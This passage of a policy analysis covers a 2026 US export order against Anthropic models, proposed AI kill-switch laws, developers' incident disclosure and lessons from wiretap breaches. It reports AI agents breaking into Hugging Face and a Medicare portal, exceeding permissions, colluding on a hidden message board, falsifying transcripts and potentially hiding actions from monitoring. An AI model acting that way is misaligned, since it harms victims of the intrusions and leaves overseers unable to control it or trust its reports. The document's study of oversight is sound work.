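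Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer containing working attack code might qualify. That argument supports a control on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, including recipes and tax questions, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

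Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. A short shutdown can therefore have its full effect before any judge rules on whether it was lawful.

### A real concern, an overreaction or a reprisal

Officials gave consistent accounts of their main motive. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government acted after another company reported a jailbreak and after it failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Lutnick lifted the order after Anthropic changed its safeguards, which fits these accounts. The government's treatment of another developer fits them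 too, since Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June the company released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

But the official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. If this was the real reason, Anthropic couldn't get the lockdown lifted by fixing a jailbreak or improving its safeguards, because it had no control over the government's systems.

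The charge of overreaction rests mainly on Anthropic's tests of other models and on how the government reached its decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order had no interagency review and needed none (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that it was based on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risks itself. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers thought highly of the original safeguards. They may have reached this view only after the order, but Kessler's testimony doesn't establish what they had told Lutnick before it.

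The nationality rule made the order poorly suited to its purpose, even if the danger was real. Christakis points out that the rule would have let an American criminal use the model while shutting out a French engineer protecting a hospital. European politicians from several parties called the order a kill switch aimed at Europe. Christakis rejects that reading because Americans lost access to the models too.

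Those who suspect a reprisal point to Anthropic's ongoing dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict models with comparable hacking abilities. One official complained to FOX Business about Anthropic's "recklessness" and a loss of trust, but that complaint could reflect either a safety problem or a grudge.

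The evidence of retaliation is circumstantial. Hegseth runs a different department, and his pleasure afterwards doesn't show that he had any part in the decision. The warning came from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and would lose money if the company suffered. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, though a company hoping to get its models back had good reason to be polite. A government that wanted to punish Anthropic could also have kept the controls in place much longer.

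Overreaction seems the most likely explanation. Officials appear to have believed the danger was serious, and they acted without showing that they had compared Fable 5 with models already available. Bad relations could have made them quicker to act and less willing to listen without being the reason for the order. The events of June give more reason to doubt the overseer's competence and legitimacy than its honesty.

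Several facts could change that judgement. On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked what technical tests the order was based on, whether the department had applied the same standard to other models, when officials had first raised the problem with the company, and who would decide to restore access. When the order ended, FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it wasn't immediately clear what had changed officials' minds. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards by then, but had also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a significant amount of computing power for their research. These promises may well improve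 safety, but they also show how much a company may offer when its newest product is shut off and one official decides when to restore it.

The order continued to have influence after it ended. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and R Street notes that the executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". A company deciding whether to volunteer has to take those tools into account.

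### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Two of the four members who wrote to Lutnick introduced bills on 23 July that would give the government explicit powers to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is the main sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, according to his office's website.

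The bill covers AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Its $500 million revenue test counts what the company earned from the system in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary of Homeland Security must update the definitions of who and what the bill covers, so the official giving the orders would also help decide who has to obey them.

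The Secretary couldn't rewrite the definition of a covered incident, which is the trigger for an emergency order. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, there are four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
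- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- There is a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues an unintended goal.

Only the second requires a minimum level of harm. If a coding agent deletes a line from a log to cover up its own mistake, it has arguably hidden an action from a monitoring mechanism, and the Secretary could declare a covered incident. The response would have to be proportionate, so an order to shut down the whole model over one deleted line should fail in court. But a broad trigger lets an official choose which of many small incidents to act on, and that choice could favour some companies over others.

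The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. The same two officials would consider the company's 48-hour petition, which fails if they don't answer within five days. This rule stops them from keeping the company out of court by never replying, but it also lets them refuse without giving reasons for a judge to examine. Only the company could then go to the appeals court, the District of Columbia Circuit, which would have no deadline to rule under the bill.

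A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day. Even the larger penalty might not compel a frontier developer, because a full year of defiance would cost at most $7.3 billion, less than 1 per cent of the $900 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in June. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which is probably the stronger threat.

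Secrecy would make the Secretary's decisions hard for outsiders to judge. The bill would exempt nonpublic information that companies submit under it from freedom-of-information laws at every level of government. Companies have good reason to want this, since a report about a weakness could help an attacker. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, explaining the decision and naming the company, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require anyone to publish it. The bill also sets no end point for emergency orders and no expiry date for the powers themselves.

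### The June order under the bill

The bill probably wouldn't have permitted the June order. Anthropic said no jailbreak disclosed to it had led to harm. Fable 5 hadn't resisted a shutdown, and nobody accused it of hiding anything. An official's best argument would be that this was a loss-of-control scenario, since a jailbroken model behaves contrary to its developer's instructions and hacking is arguably a high-stakes context. But the bill excludes events during structured testing, and Amazon's researchers appear to have been testing the model. Lutnick also acted on a risk, whereas the bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to first find that an incident had already occurred.

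The $500 million test may also exclude new models. Fable 5 was three days old, so it had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill wouldn't cover a frontier model until at least the January after its release, which leaves out the period when officials know least about how it behaves. Applying the test to a company's whole family of models would avoid this gap. The sponsors should specify which they mean.

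| | June 2026 | Under the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for acting | A reported jailbreak | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary, with no interagency review | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Who loses access | Foreigners in law, everyone in practice | Whoever the order names, in proportion to the incident |
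| What Congress learns | Members had to write and ask | A report on each order, with no deadline |
| How to object | Apply for a licence, or sue | Petition within 48 hours, then go to the appeals court |
| When it ends | "Until further notice" | No time limit stated |

The bill's appeal process might not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner. Anthropic would have had to petition by the evening of Sunday 14 June, and if officials had not responded, the petition would have counted as refused by the following Friday. The case would then have gone to an appeals court 11 days before Lutnick relented, and appeals courts rarely decide complicated cases that quickly. The right to sue would still have strengthened Anthropic's position in negotiations, and a judgment would have clarified the law for the next company.

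Lutnick could still have sent his letter under the bill, since it does not change the export powers. A government whose export order was failing in court could also look for a covered incident. The Remote Access Security Act would remove the main legal objection to the export route. To close that route, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way officials may restrict access to a commercially available model. It might reasonably make an exception for exporting the weights themselves, since anyone who has them can run the model beyond the reach of any order.

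The bill is also a poor match for the incident that gave it momentum. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes testing and covers only systems offered to others. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, which may explain the mismatch.

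### Rival proposals

The other bill of 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, is better suited to a danger that hasn't yet caused harm. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also signed the letter to Lutnick, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could act before a model's release, without waiting for ten deaths, but they would have to predict a catastrophe, which is harder than establishing that one has happened.

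If Anthropic's tests were sound, a jailbreak that eight other models could match would be unlikely to qualify as an imminent catastrophe. But the department that issued the June order would decide whether it did. The bill would add some independent expertise by having the government license outside organisations to assess companies. Their findings could embarrass a Secretary who exaggerated a risk, but only if someone outside the department could read them.

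Neither bill had become law by late November. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to introduce it again. The FRONTIER Act had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws offering more protection, but the full text still wasn't out a week later.

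Members of both parties support a kill switch. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, opposes a moratorium because he expects China to carry on, but he told a conference in October that companies must be able to stop a system that goes rogue. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Lieu agreed with him on both points. A shutdown law appeals to people who reject a general pause because it seems to have no drawbacks until something goes wrong. Events in June showed that it can also do harm when officials are mistaken about whether something has gone wrong.

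In Britain, the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems posing a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly reported in *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* that 11 MPs from more than one party supported it but the government hadn't endorsed it. ControlAI also supports the amendment.

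The amendment would require data-centre operators to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After an incident, they could restart only once they had reduced the risk and set up monitoring. The minister would have to give them as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. A judge might then review an order before it took effect, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't provide for. In an emergency, though, "as much notice as possible" might mean ten minutes. An operator that only rents out computers may also know too little about a customer's AI system to argue that it is safe.

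The British switch would reach only computers in Britain. It could stop a dangerous system running in a London data centre, but not one in Virginia that was attacking London hospitals. It also would not have helped British users of Fable 5, who lost the model because of a decision in Washington. A national kill switch lets a country turn off AI systems on its soil, but does not secure its access to the systems it depends on.

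### When nobody answers the letter

The June order worked quickly because Anthropic controlled every computer through which the public could reach the models, and chose to obey. Such an order would not stop a system that had copied itself onto other people's machines, and in that case the danger is that the government has too little power. Colgan and colleagues at Brown University found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to such a system in time.

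A company's own switch has similar limits. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that developers are building ways to stop their systems in an emergency, but that there is no single off switch and researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Strong models run across many computers at once. The AI Kill Switch Act gives nobody new power over the electricity supply or over the owners of other computers that a system might have spread to.

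The United States can already shut down a law-abiding company in an evening, on evidence it doesn't publish, but it might be unable to stop a rogue system. More power to give orders would mainly add to its control over law-abiding companies. The British amendment comes closer to addressing the neglected problem of rogue systems, because it would have operators install equipment and practise using it before an emergency. That equipment is useful against an escaped system, but it would also let a minister stop a cooperative company without the company's help.

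### How outsiders could tell

Checking whether a government uses such a power as it says it does takes more than one order; it takes a pattern of orders and a record of the incidents that led to none. Suppose officials learn of 12 similar incidents in a year, six of them at companies that have criticised the president, and issue three orders, all against his critics. If they had picked three incidents at random, the chance that all three would involve critics is 20 in 220, or about 9 per cent. That is suspicious but far from proof. Without a record of the nine incidents on which officials took no action, nobody could calculate that chance or see that a captured overseer had spared a favoured company.

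Officials should therefore write down their reasons on the day they issue an order, and what the company must do to get the order lifted. In June, such a record would have shown whether they were waiting for a better safeguard or for the government to strengthen its own systems. It would also have made it easier to tell whether Anthropic's other promises were related to the jailbreak.

They should also run the same test on comparable models and keep the results. If Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit, an honest department would have to restrict it too, explain why the two models should be treated differently, or leave Fable 5 unrestricted. Some of this evidence would have to stay secret while attackers could still exploit the flaw. An inspector general or a judge could read it in the meantime, and officials could publish most of it once the company had fixed the flaw. The record would need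 to include who raised the alarm, since a company that reports a rival's model may be trying to protect the public, its own sales or both.

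## Do companies report and stop their own dangerous systems?

When the US government ordered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, Anthropic's staff had to turn them off. Developers control most of the working off-switches for frontier AI, so plans to prevent a catastrophe usually assume that a developer will notice when a system becomes dangerous, admit it and shut the system down. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted valuable work over safety problems. But outsiders publicly reported several of OpenAI's incidents before the company acknowledged them.

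### Why a company might delay

A company loses revenue while a model is off, and its rivals keep working. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public but has since delayed the plan, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Admitting an incident can also lead to lawsuits or prosecution. After OpenAI's agents broke into a Medicare website, the Australian government set up a task force that would consider whether anyone had committed a crime, according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

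A company's staff may also depend on the system they would have to stop. At OpenAI, agents now do some of the troubleshooting that support teams used to do (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the dangerous system and the models defending against it are versions of the same model, shutting that model down would also remove the defense.

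There are reasons to act quickly as well. A runaway agent can damage its developer's own computers, and a company that hides an incident usually looks worse if someone else reveals it. Suppose a prompt report would cost a company $10 million in lost business and legal fees, while exposure by somebody else would cost $40 million. Keeping quiet is then cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below one in four. Even an executive who cares only about money will report incidents if outsiders are likely enough to find them. (An executive who wanted to use the system to seize power would be harder to persuade.)

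### Who found out first

Hugging Face revealed the July attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report traces the warning signs back to May, when agents in training got onto the internet without permission and an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents taking a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. They shut it down, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

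Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose agents had carried it out (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised a separate alarm on 19 July, its staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company told the public on 21 July.

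OpenAI admitted its part within about a day of discovering it but took longer to stop the model. Staff halted the hacking tests on 20 July but didn't stop all training and use of the main model responsible until 25 July. They found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. This looks more like incompetence than dishonesty, because the leaders who could have acted on the earlier signs didn't understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it designed that monitoring after learning what to look for.

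The Medicare case raises more doubt about the company's candour. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It saw non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, says OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company told the government on 10 September, at least 29 days later and 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public.

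Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting something it could probably have hidden. But if a company can hide breaches, nobody can tell from the ones it reports how many others it has kept to itself.

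The Australian authorities did not act especially quickly either. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took almost 36 hours to notice the email and another four days to take the portal offline. On 18 September, its security chief said he would ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The prime minister's office heard about the breach the next day. If a law made companies report only to the government, the public would still depend on officials to tell them, and officials may have their own reasons to wait.

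OpenAI chose not to disclose a third incident. From mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a dormant German wiki for programmers. Outside researchers reconstructed the incident and published their account on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day. The company said it had kept quiet because the behaviour resembled incidents it had already shared (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing while it was under pressure over Hugging Face.

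US law did not require OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Fortune (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met its deadline, if it had one. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents doesn't fit clearly into either category.

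On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such behaviour, under which researchers report incidents to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. It also disclosed six more incidents, at least three of which it had discovered on 25 May, 114 days earlier. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In Anthropic's best-known case, Claude models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reports that the incidents dated back to April and that Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July.

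| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister, late September |
| German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before September, according to Reuters | Outside researchers and Reuters, early September |
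| Claude test breaches | From April | Not established here | Anthropic, 30 July |

### Promises and pauses

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may just let a less careful one take the lead. But the change makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

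A pledge that remains in a company's written rules can be just as hard to rely on if the company decides what it means. In February, safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own rules required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the rules applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could. Fortune (2026) noted in July that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated independently for days, and so seemed to meet even OpenAI's narrower test.

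OpenAI has nevertheless stopped work that no law required it to stop. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. New monitoring alone added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. When an alert indicates activity that appears to cross a critical security boundary, staff must now pause that activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

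OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, but didn't announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the two groups had not verified the fixes.

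The company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is better evidence of restraint than a short pause in training, because OpenAI acted on its own tests and gave up a product that customers would have paid for.

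Anthropic took similar steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had dropped its pause pledge six months earlier, so a company can pause risky work without having promised to.

Both companies were under heavy public scrutiny by then, and neither stopped everything. OpenAI says its August pause did not halt all its research. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will accept weeks of delay after a public embarrassment. They are much weaker evidence of what it would do if nobody else knew of the danger and stopping meant losing to competitors.

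### What outsiders could check

The most thorough outside account of the Hugging Face attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps they had identified.

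OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, which left out the warning signs in May. The company's response and planned fixes were outside the scope, so METR didn't check why staff had let the tests continue. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR said that, except where noted, the company made no cuts that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. It stands by its findings but admits that it considered whether developers would invite investigators in again when it made some drafting and redaction decisions.

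The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. With this fuller access, they could test whether the developer's explanation of an incident was correct.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, now have office space at Anthropic, company equipment and access to many internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that other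 evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic also pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accountants face a similar conflict of interest when they also sell consulting services to their clients.

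OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

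The accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes it as encouraging each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, so the accord may have given it a reason to sign them. But if OpenAI stopped cooperating, the accord would give the evaluators no legal right to stay.

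Employees know things that a company might not show an evaluator, but they can lose their jobs for passing them on. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The company's policy on raising concerns lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Any company needs a rule like this to protect its secrets, but Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from the people they interview, whether or not the dismissals were fair.

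Whistleblower protection would depend less on the company's permission than the other checks do, because employees already have access. To be useful, the law would need to protect people who give safety information to an approved evaluator as well as those who go to a regulator. It would also need to let them show documents, since an evaluator can't do much with an accusation the company denies.

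### Comparing companies' reports with independent logs

The best evidence so far has come from records the developers didn't control. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions from its own systems. According to the writer Dubach, its dates for the break-in match OpenAI's. The wiki's edit history let outsiders rebuild deleted pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Services Australia searched its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI's email described.

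Independent records also protect a developer against false records produced by its own systems. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, so even an honest company could publish a false account if it relied on those transcripts alone.

Regularly comparing companies' incident reports with outsiders' records could help estimate how much companies leave out. Suppose a developer files 100 incident reports in a year with an independent body, which keeps them sealed. Website owners, working only from their own logs, find 20 incidents involving that developer's agents, and 15 of those are among the 100. The developer has then reported about 75 per cent of the incidents that outsiders could find. If it was equally likely to report the others, there were about 133 in all. It might report a smaller share of the others, because it would know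 that nobody else could see them. The body would also need to record when each report arrived, or a company could wait until a victim complained and then claim it had been about to report the incident.

OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of them could make a first comparison by searching their own logs for activity that the company hadn't mentioned. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its own records, which suggests that it takes the search seriously, but outside records are needed to show how much it has missed or withheld.

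Incidents that never leave a developer's own computers are harder to check, because no outside victim has a log of them. An outside body could keep a copy of every serious monitoring alert, with the time it came in and what staff decided, in a form the company couldn't edit. An auditor could then easily test OpenAI's 30-minute rule by counting the alerts that staff failed to clear in time and checking how many of those led to a pause. The auditor could also reopen alerts that staff dismissed, such as the one on 27 June, when they let the hacking test continue.

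## Can access built for the authorities be kept from others?

Even if an overseer is honest, someone else can steal its powers. For more than thirty years, telephone companies have had to build in ways for the police to listen to calls, so wiretapping is the best test of whether access built for the authorities can be kept from others.

Exceptional access is a deliberate way into a protected system, reserved for the authorities. Lawful interception is the telephone version, in which a company lets officials hear a customer's calls, or see whom the customer is calling, after a court or another legal authority has approved it. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to be able to pick out one customer's calls and deliver them to the government without exposing other customers' calls. Regulators extended the duty to broadband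 and many internet phone services in 2005.

Under limits Congress put in the law, officials can't dictate how carriers design their equipment, and carriers don't have to decrypt messages if they don't hold the key. A tap inside a carrier's premises needs both legal authorisation and the deliberate action of a carrier employee. This gives the employee a chance to refuse an improper order, but it only helps if nobody can start a tap without her.

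### The Athens phones

From about August 2004 until March 2005, intruders used tapping functions built for the authorities to listen to more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network. Their targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers, senior military officers and an employee of the American embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* (2007) that the tapping functions had come with the supplier's software, although Vodafone had never bought the system for ordering and recording lawful taps. When the intruders turned the functions on, Vodafone therefore had no list of approved taps to compare with what its network was doing.

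In January 2005 some customers' text messages failed to arrive, and Vodafone asked the supplier, Ericsson, to find out why. While investigating, Ericsson's engineers came across the intruders' software in early March. Vodafone removed it before telling the government. The removal probably alerted the intruders and ruined the best chance of tracing them. The public did not learn of the intrusion until February 2006.

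Nobody has proved who did it, and no court is known to have convicted anyone. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former American embassy official. The same year, the journalist James Bamford reported, relying partly on an unnamed former official, that US intelligence had set up the taps with Greek consent to protect the Olympics, then secretly kept them running. A Vodafone network manager died the day after the company removed the software, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Greece had not investigated his death adequately. If Bamford is right, the outsider was an ally the government had invited in, and the danger came from access the government had allowed but had no way to end.

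### Salt Typhoon

American carriers had the recording systems that Vodafone lacked, but intruders still got into their networks. In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state, had entered several carriers' networks and might have reached the systems they used for court-ordered wiretaps. In November, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed much of this and said the group had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

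The reported targets included Donald Trump, JD Vance and staff of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine affected US carriers, and officials thought the intruders had been inside their networks for one to two years. The cybersecurity agency's director at the time said its staff had first seen the group on federal networks without knowing that the activity was part of a larger campaign. In August 2025, agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries traced related activity back to at least 2021. China denies involvement.

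The stolen wiretap information may have been more useful than the calls. A foreign spy service with a list of the people the FBI is monitoring would know which of its agents had attracted the FBI's attention and which were still safe to use.

No one has proved that the group first got in through the wiretap systems. It may have entered elsewhere and reached them later, and it could have stolen ordinary call records even if CALEA had never existed. The case is therefore good evidence that a capable intruder can reach systems reserved for the authorities, but weak evidence that those systems caused the rest of the breach. A federal review board was investigating, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, before they had published any findings. The same month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks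 against unlawful access, but it reversed that ruling in November 2025.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government tried to extend exceptional access from the telephone network to encryption. It announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt phone calls. Two government bodies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authorisation could get both halves and listen to the calls.

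Privacy campaigners, computer scientists and much of the industry objected. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found an embarrassing flaw in the design that let users keep the encryption while locking the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes chip tracking, wrongly describes the flaw as giving unauthorised people the access built for the government. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center, and the plan failed.

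Clipper is no evidence of whether the two bodies could have kept the keys safe for twenty years, because the objection succeeded so early. But it shows the value of letting outsiders examine a design, since within months Blaze found a problem that the government had missed or underrated.

### Keys under doormats

Blaze and 14 other security experts made the general case against exceptional access in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They were answering officials who wanted companies to be able to unlock encrypted phones and messages. They had three main objections:

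- Good systems delete keys soon after use, so that somebody who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. A company that must decrypt messages on request has to keep the keys or create extra ones.
- Every new feature can interact with the rest of a system in ways its designers didn't expect. Secrecy makes this worse, because few people can test a feature meant for covert investigations.
- Whoever holds the keys becomes a prize for attackers. One successful theft could expose millions of people.

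They also asked which governments would get access. A company that built a way in for the FBI would find it hard to refuse China the same access.

Law enforcement officials reply that courts have long been able to authorise searches, and that no product a company sells should put evidence beyond the courts' reach. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said in 2014 that he wanted a front door, used openly and under clear legal rules. In 2019 Attorney General William Barr argued that no system is perfectly secure. He asked whether it was reasonable to give up lawful access to raise a product's protection from 99 to 99.5 per cent of foreseeable threats. He added that companies already guard the powerful keys they use to approve software updates, and that he knew of no case in which a thief had used those keys to defeat encryption.

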